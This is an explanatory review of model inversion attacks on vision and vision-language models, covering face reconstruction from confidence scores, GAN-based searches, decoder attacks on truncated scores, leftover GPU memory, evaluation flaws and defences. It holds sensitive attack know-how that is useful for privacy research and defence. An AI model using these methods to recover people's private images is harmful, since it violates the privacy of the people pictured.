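# Recovering private images from deployed vision models: model inversion and leaked memory

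## How an image passes through a vision model and where copies remain

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of an object, the identity of a face, or the likely finding in a chest X-ray. People give such models private pictures, and each picture leaves traces in the answer and in the intermediate numbers the network computes. The hardware also holds copies of the image in memory, sometimes after the program has ended.

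Since about 2014, security researchers have tried to recover images from these traces. *Model inversion* means working backwards from what a model outputs or computes to the data behind it. Reading *memory residue*, the data that a finished program leaves in memory, is closer to ordinary computer forensics. Inversion requires guessing whatever the trace does not contain, while leftover memory may hold the image itself. The image may be one the model was trained on or an *inference input*, which a user gives a trained model to analyse.

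### From file to scores

ResNet-50 is a convenient model to follow because it is common and its sizes are public. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as one of a family of networks that sort images into 1,000 classes.

A phone photograph starts as a compressed file. A program decodes the file into pixels in the computer's main memory, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, so a 12-megapixel photo becomes 36 million numbers. Most of them never reach the model. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, documents preprocessing for its ResNet-50 model that shrinks the image to 256 pixels on the shorter side and cuts a 224 × 224 square from the middle. The preprocessing then rescales the values to between 0 and 1 and normalises them with a fixed mean and spread for each colour. The cropped square covers about 57% of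 the frame of a 4:3 photo. Even a perfect copy of the model's input is a small, cropped version of the photograph. Small print is probably gone, but a face in the middle would still be recognisable.

The remaining 150,528 numbers go to the accelerator, the chip that does most of the arithmetic, usually a graphics processor (GPU). Whether this makes another physical copy depends on the machine. A GPU built into the same package as the main processor shares the system's memory, while a separate graphics card has its own (Wang and Oswald, 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*).

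The first layer slides 64 small filters across the image in steps of two pixels. Each filter produces a 112 × 112 map of how strongly its pattern appears at each place. The numbers the network computes between the image and the answer, like those in these maps, are its *features*. Four groups of layers then turn the maps into smaller but more numerous ones, and the network averages each of the last 2,048 maps to a single number. A final layer converts those 2,048 numbers into a *confidence score* for each class, which is the model's estimate of how likely that class is.

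| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape | Numbers | Relative to input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 1 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 | 5.3 |
| After layer group 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 5.3 |
| After layer group 2 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 2.7 |
| After layer group 3 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | 1.3 |
| After layer group 4 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 0.67 |
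| After averaging | 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.014 |
| Confidence scores | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 |

Once the next layers have used a layer's features, inference software can overwrite them with later ones. What remains in memory at the end of a run depends on the *memory layout*, meaning where the program stores its data and in what order.

### What the counts can and cannot settle

If each input value can take only 256 levels, there are 2^1,204,224 possible inputs, but 1,000 scores of 32 bits each allow at most 2^32,000 different lists of scores. An enormous number of images must therefore share the same scores, and no method can use the scores alone to tell them apart. For this reason, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues call inversion ill-posed in their survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), meaning that the data do not determine a single solution.

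This offers less protection than it seems to, because nearly all of those images look like static and an attacker can ignore them. An *image prior*, which is built-in or learned knowledge of what images look like (such as a generative model trained on faces), narrows the candidates to plausible pictures. We can't tell by counting whether the few that remain closely resemble the right image or are plausible but wrong.

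A layer can output many numbers without the image being recoverable from them. The first convolution of ResNet-50 outputs five times as many numbers as it takes in, but many of them repeat one another, and the network then sets the negative ones to zero. The number of values that vary independently matters more than the total. In one result from the survey by Zhou and colleagues, removing the shortcut connections from the last group of layers in a ResNet-101 face classifier cut an attack's success against training faces from 83.0% to 6.8%, although the change left every layer's output the same size. A milder redesign, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.5 points, cut the attack's success only to 58.7%. Depth is also a rough guide. Deeper layers discard more fine detail, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the protection varies with the architecture and the task.

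### Three aims under one name

Researchers use "model inversion" for attacks with at least three goals. An attacker may want a typical image of a class, such as a face that the classifier assigns to a particular employee, whether or not it matches any real photograph. The attacker may instead want an actual photograph from the training set, or a specific image given to the model at inference, such as a scan that a patient submitted this morning.

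The literature does not reliably distinguish recovering individual samples from reconstructing an image that represents a class. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues published an early and much-cited inversion attack on a face classifier. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists the attack as recovering individual samples, while Zhou and colleagues list its result as a class-representative image. The distinction matters because a class-representative face may reveal a person's appearance without reproducing any actual picture of them.

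In *SoK*, a review of ten reconstruction attacks, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) matched each reconstruction to the nearest training image and counted the share of the training set that received a match. For one attack, which trains a *decoder* (a second network that turns scores back into images), the share was 51% with 2,000 training faces and 8% with 20,000. None of the ten attacks reproduced its target set exactly. Wen and colleagues conclude that the attacks tend to capture general information about the training data rather than the details of single images, which seems the natural reading.

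Recovering an inference input is another separate problem. The attacker has scores or features computed from that image, whereas an attacker seeking training data often has only a model whose parameters were shaped by many images. Success at one aim is weak evidence about the others. Zhou and colleagues' formal definition of model inversion covers only training data, but their survey also includes attacks on inputs in split inference, where a user's device runs a network's first layers and a server runs the rest.

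### Where the attacker stands

The attacker with the least access is a customer who can only send queries and read the answers. An attack with this level of access is called an *output-only attack*. It is considerably easier when the service returns every confidence score instead of just the winning label, because the attacker can use the scores to tell whether a guess is getting closer, which is mostly impossible with the label alone.

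Someone who sees the features has far more information about the image. In split inference, that could be the server's operator rather than an intruder, because the operator receives features as part of the service and can analyse them separately while still following the protocol.

Other attackers do not use the model's official interface. In a shared data centre, a stranger's program may run on the same chip as the victim's, at the same time or just afterwards. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) classes this as remote access because the attacker works entirely through software. Physical access means having the device in hand, for example to attach a probe to a smart camera's power line. The paper also distinguishes passive attackers, who only observe, from active ones, who interfere with the system and so tend to leave detectable traces.

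An attacker's knowledge and data matter as much as their position. Many attacks assume the attacker knows the model's parameters. Many also need *auxiliary data*, images the attacker already has that resemble the private ones. Assumptions about this data vary widely. Wen and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows only that the private images are human faces from one who already has images of the specific person. An attack that works only with images of the specific person threatens far fewer people.

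### Why memory outlives the program

A running program requests a block of memory from the system (allocation), writes into it, and later returns it (freeing). Freeing usually marks the block as available without erasing it, so the old contents stay in the chips until something overwrites them or the power goes off. If another program then receives the block unchanged, it can read the data the first program left.

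Operating systems generally prevent this in main memory by writing zeros over a block before giving it to a different program, so that users sharing a machine cannot read each other's data. This protection does not cover memory reused within the same program. IntervalZero's *Zeroing Memory at Allocation*, a manual page for real-time software on Windows, explains that memory requested through the Windows call VirtualAlloc arrives zeroed, but memory from the C language's standard malloc function is not guaranteed to, because malloc may recycle a block the same program used earlier. The page recommends switching off extra zeroing, for speed, once developers are sure that their programs do not rely on it.

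According to *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs* (Madabhushi, Kundu and Holcomb, 2024), many GPUs, embedded systems and FPGAs (chips whose circuits users can reconfigure) have private memory that the host's operating system does not directly control. Having the operating system supervise every access would be too slow. The manufacturer's software is therefore responsible for *memory clearing*, which means overwriting memory before another program or user can read it, but it may skip this step. Wang and Oswald report that GPUs historically lacked the safeguards of main processors and that data left in their memory was more exposed.

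Public evidence is mixed on whether NVIDIA's GPUs clear freed memory. A post in the forum thread *When i release the gpumat from bufferPoll,but data is still in memory* quotes NVIDIA's documentation for its standard allocation call: "The memory is not cleared." In another thread, *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, a developer found that a 16-gigabyte request took 300–400 milliseconds immediately after a block of that size was freed, but only 20–30 milliseconds after a one-second pause. A former NVIDIA employee replied that the company's software had scrubbed freed memory since before 2014. The documentation and the reply can both be true, since the software may clear memory even if its documentation doesn't guarantee it. The delay disappeared when the developer's program kept its freed memory in a pool for reuse, presumably because nothing needed scrubbing.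 Forum posts are weak evidence for a security guarantee, but the timings show why engineers are tempted to avoid clearing memory.

An accelerator also has small, fast memories next to its computing units, which have to be cleared separately. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* page describes a feature that clears these memories between jobs on AMD's GPUs. Enabling it makes programs take turns on the chip.

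### How to judge a reconstruction

The simplest measure is pixel error. *Mean squared error* (MSE) is the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction over all n pixel values: MSE = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². An MSE of zero means the images are identical. *Peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) puts MSE on a logarithmic scale where higher is better, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value. With values between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels. An image recovered intact from leftover memory should have an error of zero. Images reconstructed by model inversion seldom come close, and pixel error is a crude measure for them because a sharp picture shifted by a few pixels can score worse than a grey blur.

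The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network and measures the distance between their features, so a lower score means the images are more alike. Both are meant to reflect how similar the images look to people, and *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) calls SSIM highly consistent with human perception.

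Image-similarity measures such as SSIM seem to be unreliable for judging reconstructions. In Wen and colleagues' test with 20,000 training faces, an attack that adjusts pixels directly averaged an SSIM of 0.35 against the nearest training images, while one that searches a generative model's faces averaged 0.16. A higher SSIM means greater similarity, yet the reviewers judged the generative attack by eye to be among the best and the other poor. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) compared similarity measures with human judgement in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*. Five annotators looked at each reconstruction and either picked its class from a list of about 20 or, for faces, decided whether it showed the same person as the original. The majority decided whether the image counted as recognisable. The team then ranked 14 classifiers by how much they leaked, once by human judgement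 and once by each measure. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

Having people judge reconstructions is slow and expensive, so most inversion studies use a second model instead. They train another classifier on the same private classes and count a reconstruction as a success if that classifier identifies it as the target person. In Sun and colleagues' preliminary test, two such classifiers agreed with people at 0.70 and 0.50, better than SSIM or LPIPS did. But Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that the method can fail badly. When reconstructions did not resemble the target, second models still identified them as the target in 74% to 98% of cases. The same models misidentified ordinary photographs of other people as the target less than 1% of the time.

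The difference probably comes from the attacks. Sun and colleagues' reconstructions came from methods that match gradients, the signals that update a model during training. Those in Ho and colleagues' test came from searches for images that a classifier scores highly, and such a search can settle on patterns that classifiers recognize but people don't. A second classifier trained on images of the same people is likely to score those patterns highly too. Ho and colleagues propose evaluating the reconstructions with a general-purpose multimodal language model instead, since it has not learned the same classification task.

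## Recovering a typical face from a classifier's confidence scores

Model inversion became widely known through a face-recognition experiment. Face-recognition services commonly returned a confidence score along with a name. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used those scores to produce a recognisable picture of a person's face, starting with only the person's name and access to the model.

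An earlier attack from the same group inferred a patient's genetic marker from a model that suggested doses of the drug warfarin. It tried each possible value of the marker and kept the most plausible one. Trying every possible face image is infeasible because even the small images in the 2015 experiment had about 10,300 pixels, so the new attack builds the image step by step.

The model gives person k a score f_k(x) when its input is image x. The attack looks for the image that the model most confidently labels as person k by minimising c(x) = 1 − f_k(x). It starts from a black image and calculates the *gradient*, which lists how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats until the score stops improving.

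### The line-up test

Fredrikson and his co-authors trained three models on the AT&T face database, which has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. They used seven photographs per person for training and kept three for testing. Their simplest model, softmax regression, computes the 40 scores directly from the pixels. It misidentified 7.5% of the test photographs, compared with 4.2% for a network with one hidden layer and 3.3% for a network with two.

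To test whether people could recognize the reconstructed faces, the team hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was not there. The target was among the five in 80% of the trials. For the softmax model, workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall, and picked out the target up to 87% of the time when the target was present. Random guessing among the six answers would be right about 17% of the time. Workers did worse with the blurrier faces from the two deeper models, but still at least twice as well as guessing.

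The paper also reports nearly 95% accuracy for "skilled" workers, defined as those who completed at least five of the tasks and got at least 75% right. Selecting people by their score on the test is bound to raise the average, so the overall figure of 75% is fairer. A line-up is also a fairly easy test, because if the other four people are chosen at random, a picture that shows little more than glasses and a hairline may be enough to identify the right person.

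All of these results relied on the model's weights to calculate the gradient. An attacker who sees only scores has to estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly and querying the model again, which takes roughly 20,000 queries per step. This worked well against softmax regression and took about a minute. Against the deeper models, the team estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days per face. The output-only attack of 2015 was therefore practical only against softmax regression, which has no hidden layers and is much simpler than any model a face-recognition company would use today.

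### Why the result is a class and not a photograph

Softmax regression is simple enough to show what the attack recovers. The model stores a list of weights w_k for each person, one weight per pixel, and the score is

f_k(x) = exp(w_k·x + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·x + b_j),

where b_k is a constant. The direction that raises person k's score fastest is w_k − Σ_j f_j(x) w_j, which is person k's weights minus an average of everyone's weights. Each step adds more of this pattern to the picture. Training produced w_k by adding fractions of person k's seven photographs and subtracting fractions of other people's photographs. The reconstruction is thus a kind of composite that exaggerates whatever distinguishes person k from the other 39 people.

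This attack does not use the photographs that users submit for recognition. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers queries, so the pictures person k submits do not change the face that the attack returns. Recovering a submitted picture takes a different attack, which requires the model's scores for that picture.

### What generators of public faces changed

The 2015 method fails on modern networks. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) tested it on three deep face classifiers, and it recovered the right person approximately 0% of the time. The search found images that the classifiers labelled as the target, but these images looked like meaningless patterns to humans.

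Their solution was a learned image prior that kept the search among faces. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public photographs of people who were not in the private training set. A GAN has a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D, which rates how real an image looks. The attack then adjusts z instead of the pixels, and minimises

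−D(G(z)) − λ log f_k(G(z)).

The first term penalises unrealistic images, and the second penalises images that the classifier assigns low confidence of being person k. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

The private set was 30,000 celebrity photographs of 1,000 people, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. A second classifier identified 28% to 46% of the reconstructions as the right person, depending on which model was attacked, and included the right person in its top five guesses for 53% to 76%. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also generated faces using the public data but not the classifier. None of those matched, so the successful reconstructions relied on information from the classifier.

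Later work improved the generator and the search. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) used the target model's predictions in training the generator. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) aimed for a varied set of realistic samples of each class instead of a single best image. Also in 2022, Struppek and colleagues published the Plug & Play Attack (PPA), which uses a ready-made high-resolution face generator and has become the usual test for new defences.

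A good generator also makes it harder to tell which details came from the private data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, trained a ResNet-152 after deleting 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph. When PPA attacked this model, a second classifier still matched the resulting faces to the right person 59% of the time, compared with 63% when PPA attacked a model of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. The first model never received the missing pixels, so the attack could not have recovered them from it. Presumably, the attack recovered enough about each person's features to choose a suitable face, and the generator filled in the rest.

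The same team also tried the opposite extreme, shuffling the labels so that each "person" was a random mixture of people. The model memorised the training set almost perfectly (99.6%), but the reconstructions were very different from the training photographs. This makes sense if the attack recovers what the members of a class have in common, since a random mixture of people has no typical face.

It also limits what the attack means outside face recognition. In *The Secret Revealer*, the same attack reached 71% on a chest X-ray classifier, but the classes were diseases. A typical X-ray of a disease reveals much less about any patient than a typical image of someone's face reveals about that person.

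### Attacks that need only scores or labels

Most attacks that use generators still need the classifier's weights, because the gradient has to pass back through the classifier. These attacks therefore work when the attacker can download the model, but not when the attacker is a customer of an online service, who doesn't have the weights.

*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) lists several attacks that use a classifier's confidence scores to reconstruct images. One version of an attack called MIRROR uses a genetic algorithm to evolve candidate faces, keeping those with the highest scores. RL-MIA uses reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward, and *PPO-MI* (2025) takes a similar approach with a different learning algorithm. These attacks need a pretrained generator and every confidence score, or at least the target's. In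 Liu and Zhu's tests, RL-MIA succeeded for 54% of the targets in a palmprint classifier, where success meant that both the attacked classifier and an independent model recognised the result.

BREP-MI needs only the label the model predicts. It makes small changes to a generated face to find where the model stops labelling it as the target, then moves away from that boundary, towards images the model labels as the target more reliably. Ho and colleagues ran it against a classifier of celebrity faces, and a multimodal language model that compared the results with real photographs judged that 73% showed the right person.

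### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words, so it has no fixed list of classes to invert. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) adapted the attack in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* by using an answer as the target. They fine-tuned four open models, including LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, to reply with a name when asked who is in a picture. The attack then looks for a generated face that makes the model likely to reply with a chosen name.

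The model produces a name in several pieces, called tokens, and some depend on the image more than others. For example, once the model has written a first name, the surname may depend mostly on the text so far. The best version of the attack therefore gives token i the weight β_i = α_i / Σ_j α_j, where α_i measures how much attention the model gives the image when producing that token. This requires full access to the model, including its attention maps.

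People judged 53% to 61% of the reconstructions successful, across four models and three datasets (two of faces and one of dog breeds). The highest figure came from a dataset of unnamed people, to whom the team had assigned random names. The models could not have known these names before fine-tuning, so this result cannot be explained by what they already knew about famous people.

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked the public version of LLaVA without fine-tuning it, and showed four celebrities next to reconstructions of their faces. The resemblance suggests that released models can leak faces from their training data. But four examples don't establish a success rate, and celebrities probably appear in training data far more often than anyone else.

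### How many of the successes are real

Nearly all of these numbers come from the second-classifier test, which Ho and colleagues found unreliable. Zhang, Jia and colleagues used a different network for this test so that patterns that fooled only the target would not count, but patterns that fool the target often fool the second network too.

Ho and colleagues re-examined 27 published set-ups, using Google's Gemini 2.0 to compare each reconstruction with real photographs of the target. PPA against a ResNet-18 face classifier had a success rate of 91% under the usual evaluation, which uses a second classifier, and 28% under Gemini's. In the 23 set-ups without a defence, the second classifier accepted between 41% and 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected. No attack reached 80% under Gemini's evaluation, although several had published success rates above 90%.

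Gemini makes mistakes too, so a comparison with people is more useful. Four people looked at each of 300 reconstructions, and the team kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Of the images that people considered failures, the second classifier had counted 44% as successes and Gemini 15%. The sample is small and leaves out the hardest cases, but it suggests that the standard measure is badly inflated, though less than Gemini's figures alone imply.

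The rescored results also show how much an attack depends on its auxiliary data. Against one classifier, an attack called LOMMA succeeded 80% of the time when its generator was trained on other photographs from the same celebrity collection, but 45% of the time when it was trained on faces from Flickr.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, argue that standard tests instead miss real leaks, partly because of the second classifier used as the judge. They attacked a model that had gone through *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to ignore tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image and so to rely on features that people can see. The usual judge recognised 43% of the reconstructions, while a judge with adversarial training recognised 90% of the same images. However, the second judge shares its training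 method with the target, so it could be too lenient for the reason Ho and colleagues describe. Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as correct.

Their other reason is that researchers usually test defences with an attack whose settings never change. Smith and colleagues changed the formula that PPA minimises and let it take larger steps. Success against a range of defended and undefended face classifiers rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. These results rely on the usual second classifier, so some of the increase may be spurious. But for most models the reconstructions also moved closer to the real photographs, as measured by FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, which suggests that at least part of the increase is real.

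The two findings are compatible because a second classifier can both accept meaningless patterns and reject recognisable faces. Which error is more common depends on the model under attack. When the target was LLaVA, the second classifier recognised only 38% of the reconstructions from one face dataset, while people accepted 57%. Until researchers agree on a better way to judge reconstructions, studies with human viewers are the best evidence. They suggest that an attacker with the model's weights and a good face generator can often, but far from always, recover a recognisable face.

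### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to round the scores. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding to the nearest 0.05 left no recognisable face, and that rounding to the nearest 0.1 left no image at all. Their output-only attack depends on tiny changes in the score when one pixel changes, and rounding erases them. The top-ranked name stays the same unless two scores round to the same value, so rounding should reduce accuracy only slightly, though they do not report measuring this. They tested only the softmax model and did not try an attack adapted to rounding.

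Returning only the label does not reduce accuracy, but users can no longer see how certain the model is. It blocks attacks that need confidence scores, but not BREP-MI, which needs only labels. It also does not protect a model whose weights the attacker has.

Liu and Zhu tested two changes that a company can make without retraining. Storing the palmprint model's numbers with about 4 bits each, in a way designed to resist inversion, cut RL-MIA's success from 54% to 26% and the model's accuracy from 99.0% to 96.6%. For an iris classifier that they had already compressed, altering the output probabilities cut BREP-MI's success from 63% to 37%, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 87.6%, a large loss for a system that identifies people.

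Other defences change the training. MID penalises mutual information between the image and the prediction, meaning how much the prediction reveals about the image. BiDO penalises dependence between the image and the network's features, while rewarding dependence between the features and the correct label. TL-DMI keeps the early layers as they were after training on public images and uses private images only for the later ones. MIDRE erases random patches of the training photographs. Smith and colleagues measured all four on a ResNet-152 that recognises 530 people:

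| Defence | Accuracy on test photographs | Success of standard PPA | Success of the strongest PPA variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |

MID did badly on a second face dataset, although it seems to give good protection here with little loss of accuracy. On the second dataset, it lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.2%, and the strongest attack succeeded more often against the defended model (78%) than against the undefended one (70%).

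It is also doubtful that these defences work by limiting dependence. Torp and colleagues measured the dependence between images and features with the statistic that BiDO uses in training, and found it slightly higher in the BiDO model than in the undefended one. When they adjusted BiDO so that the statistic fell in most layers, the attack succeeded slightly more often (82% against 78%).

One proposed explanation is that the defences push a network towards features that predict the label but are invisible to people, which would prevent an attacker from reconstructing a recognisable face. The defended model is also easier to fool. Changing each pixel by at most 0.05% of its range reduced the accuracy of a model trained with TL-DMI from 91% to zero, while the undefended model's accuracy fell only from 96% to 90%.

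TL-DMI barely helps by Gemini's evaluation. Ho and colleagues found that it reduced PPA's success rate against a ResNet-101 from 84.7% to 34.2% by the usual measure, but only from 28.7% to 25.1% by Gemini's. Most of the successes it prevented by the usual measure were apparently meaningless patterns. Negative label smoothing, which trains a model to be extremely confident, lowered the success rate by Gemini's measure further, to 10.5%, but accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.2%.

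*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains why such confidence helps and describes a problem it creates. A search that starts from strangers' faces gets a near-perfect score almost immediately, so the score can't guide it closer to the target. But the model is equally confident about real strangers in front of the camera. Its average top score for people outside its training data was 0.90, compared with 0.42 for an undefended model, so it may well identify a stranger as someone on a watchlist. Defended models also still held most of the private information, since softening their scores without changing any predicted name raised the attack's success from below 30% to 84%.

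They recommend *mixup* instead, which trains on blends of two photographs with correspondingly blended labels. It reduced PPA's success from 86% to 11%, lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, and did not make the model overconfident about strangers. Smith and colleagues had tested mixup a month earlier against their modified attack on the second face dataset, and the attack's success rose from 26% to 67%. Mixup is probably worth using because it reduces accuracy so little, but the 11% figure was measured against one fixed attack.

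*Differential privacy* is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. It adds noise during training so that including or removing any one photograph hardly changes the model. Formally, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ. Here M is the training procedure, and smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. This limits how well anyone can tell whether a particular photograph was in the training set.

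A typical face does not depend on any one photograph, so a differential privacy guarantee for individual photographs doesn't directly protect it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues found it hard to train a useful face recogniser with differential privacy, so they tested it on handwritten digits instead. Even at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting, their attack did better than guessing from public data, and tightening ε from 1 to 0.1 sometimes made the attack more successful. Digits are a poor substitute for faces because everyone already knows what a typical 7 looks like. A guarantee that covered all of a person's photographs together would come closer to protecting their appearance, but it would need more noise, which would make a useful face recogniser even harder to train.

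## Recovering one particular input from its own scores

The scores for a submitted photograph depend on its lighting, pose and background as well as on who is in it. An attacker who obtains those scores can try to reconstruct the photograph itself instead of a typical face.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues presented the best-known attack of this kind at CCS, a computer-security conference, in *Neural Network Inversion in Adversarial Setting via Background Knowledge Alignment* (2019). A preprint of the work, Yang, Chang and Liang's *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019), gives the example of apps that rate a face's beauty or guess its age, whose users post the scores on social media. The attacker sees the posted scores but not the picture, and can send other pictures to the same model.

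### What the unlikely classes reveal

A classifier gives a score even to classes that are clearly wrong. Suppose two people submit photographs of golden retrievers, one on a beach and one on a sofa. These scores are invented, but the classes are among the 1,000 that ResNet-50 recognises:

| Class | Dog on a beach | Dog on a sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| Labrador retriever | 0.0600 | 0.0600 |
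| Sandbar | 0.0200 | 0.0002 |
| Studio couch | 0.0002 | 0.0200 |
| All other classes together | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |

Both photographs get the same label, the same confidence and the same runner-up. Only the small scores differ, but they are enough to tell the beach from the sofa. In a face classifier, the small scores reflect slight resemblances to hundreds of other people.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder to turn the outputs of AlexNet, an early 1,000-class network, back into images. They tested it on a photograph of a red apple and on green and blue copies of the photograph. They ran the decoder on each version three times: with all of AlexNet's outputs, with only the five largest, and with all but the five largest. The decoder could recover the apple's colour from the full set of outputs. Removing the five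 largest made little difference, so most of the information about the image was in the outputs for classes to which AlexNet assigned low probabilities.

The reconstructions were blurry, for a reason that also applies to the 2019 attack. Suppose a decoder G learns from pairs of images x and scores s by minimising the squared error E‖x − G(s)‖². The best it can do is return

G(s) = E[x | s],

which is the average of all the images that could have produced those scores, weighted by how likely each one is. Whatever those images share comes out clearly, and whatever varies between them blurs. If an attacker had only the top two scores for the retrievers, the decoder would have to return the same picture for both, probably a dog against a smear of sand, upholstery and grass.

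### Training a decoder on strangers' faces

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoder on the same public images that AlexNet had learned from. An attacker usually can't do this, because the classifier's training set is private. Yang and colleagues use auxiliary data instead. The attacker collects images a of the same general kind, sends each one to the classifier F, and trains a decoder to minimise

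C(G) = E‖G(trunc_m(F(a))) − a‖².

Here trunc_m keeps the m largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With m = 2, the list (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). A service with thousands of classes may return only the top five or ten scores, and a decoder trained on complete lists fails on shortened ones. Truncating the training scores to the length of the victim's list solves this problem. Training takes most of the computation, since reconstructing an image afterwards takes a single pass through the decoder.

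The decoder also works with the logarithms of the scores. A classifier has one *logit* per class, an unrestricted number z_i, and converts the logits to scores with the same normalisation as softmax regression. Taking the logarithm of a score s_i gives log s_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j), which recovers the logits up to a constant shared by all classes. Logarithms also make the small scores easier to use. The scores 0.02 and 0.0002 look almost alike next to 0.90, but their logarithms differ by 4.6.

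For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on FaceScrub, a collection from which they could still download 48,579 photographs of 530 people. They shrank the faces to 64 × 64 pixels and removed the colour. The classifier named the right person in 85.7% of test photographs. They then trained decoders on three kinds of auxiliary data:

- other photographs from FaceScrub
- 195,727 photographs of 9,881 other celebrities from the CelebA collection, after removing everyone who was also in FaceScrub
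- CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles

With all 530 scores, the FaceScrub decoder came closest to the original photographs. The CelebA decoder also produced recognisable faces, although none of the people were in its training data. The CIFAR10 decoder did badly, presumably because a face classifier's scores contain little information about images of frogs and trucks. In a similar test with handwritten digits, a decoder trained on only five of the ten digits reconstructed the other five fairly accurately.

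The team then repeated the attack on the CelebA photographs with only the top 10, 50 and 100 scores. The faces were recognisable even with 10 scores, whereas a decoder trained without truncation produced meaningless images from such short lists. But shorter lists gave more generic faces. A person photographed from the side came out facing the camera with 10 or 50 scores, and in profile only with 100. With 10 scores, the attack seems to recover the person's rough appearance but lose much of what was particular to the photograph. Classifiers trained to recognise fewer people also led to more generic faces, since they return fewer scores.

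The evidence for all of this is a set of randomly chosen example pictures. The preprint does not report how often people could recognise the faces or give a numerical error for any of these comparisons.

The paper does report errors for another kind of attacker, a dishonest developer who trains the classifier and later obtains its users' scores. A decoder trained only on the classifier's own training photographs had an average error of 0.107 on new photographs. Training the classifier and decoder together cut this to 0.0085 but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.8%. Adding CelebA photographs to the decoder's training data gave a slightly lower error (0.0083) without reducing the classifier's accuracy. The first decoder probably failed because classifiers are unusually confident about images they have trained on, so the scores it learned from differed from those for new photographs.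 If so, having the private training set helps an attacker less than one might expect.

### Realistic details that are wrong

Other researchers have worked on making the reconstructions sharper, mostly to understand what classifiers learn. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), a follow-up to the AlexNet work, attributed the earlier blur to averaging. It trained decoders to produce natural-looking images, but the results still looked distorted. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues judged that a person could identify only about half of the objects in the 2016 paper's eleven published reconstructions from logits.

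Teterwak and colleagues replaced the decoder with a modern generative adversarial network that takes the logits as its input. They trained the generator on the classifier's own training images, which an attacker would rarely have, but tested it on images new to both networks. These were 64 × 64 colour images from ImageNet, the dataset that supplies the usual 1,000 classes. The reconstructions generally preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, but often lost the exact positions of objects, how many there were, and whether the picture was mirrored. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images and chose the new method's version as closer to the original 87.5% of the time.

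Using logits probably gave only a small advantage over using ordinary scores. Normalisation removes only the constant they share, so a service that returns every score at full precision reveals nearly all the information in the logits.

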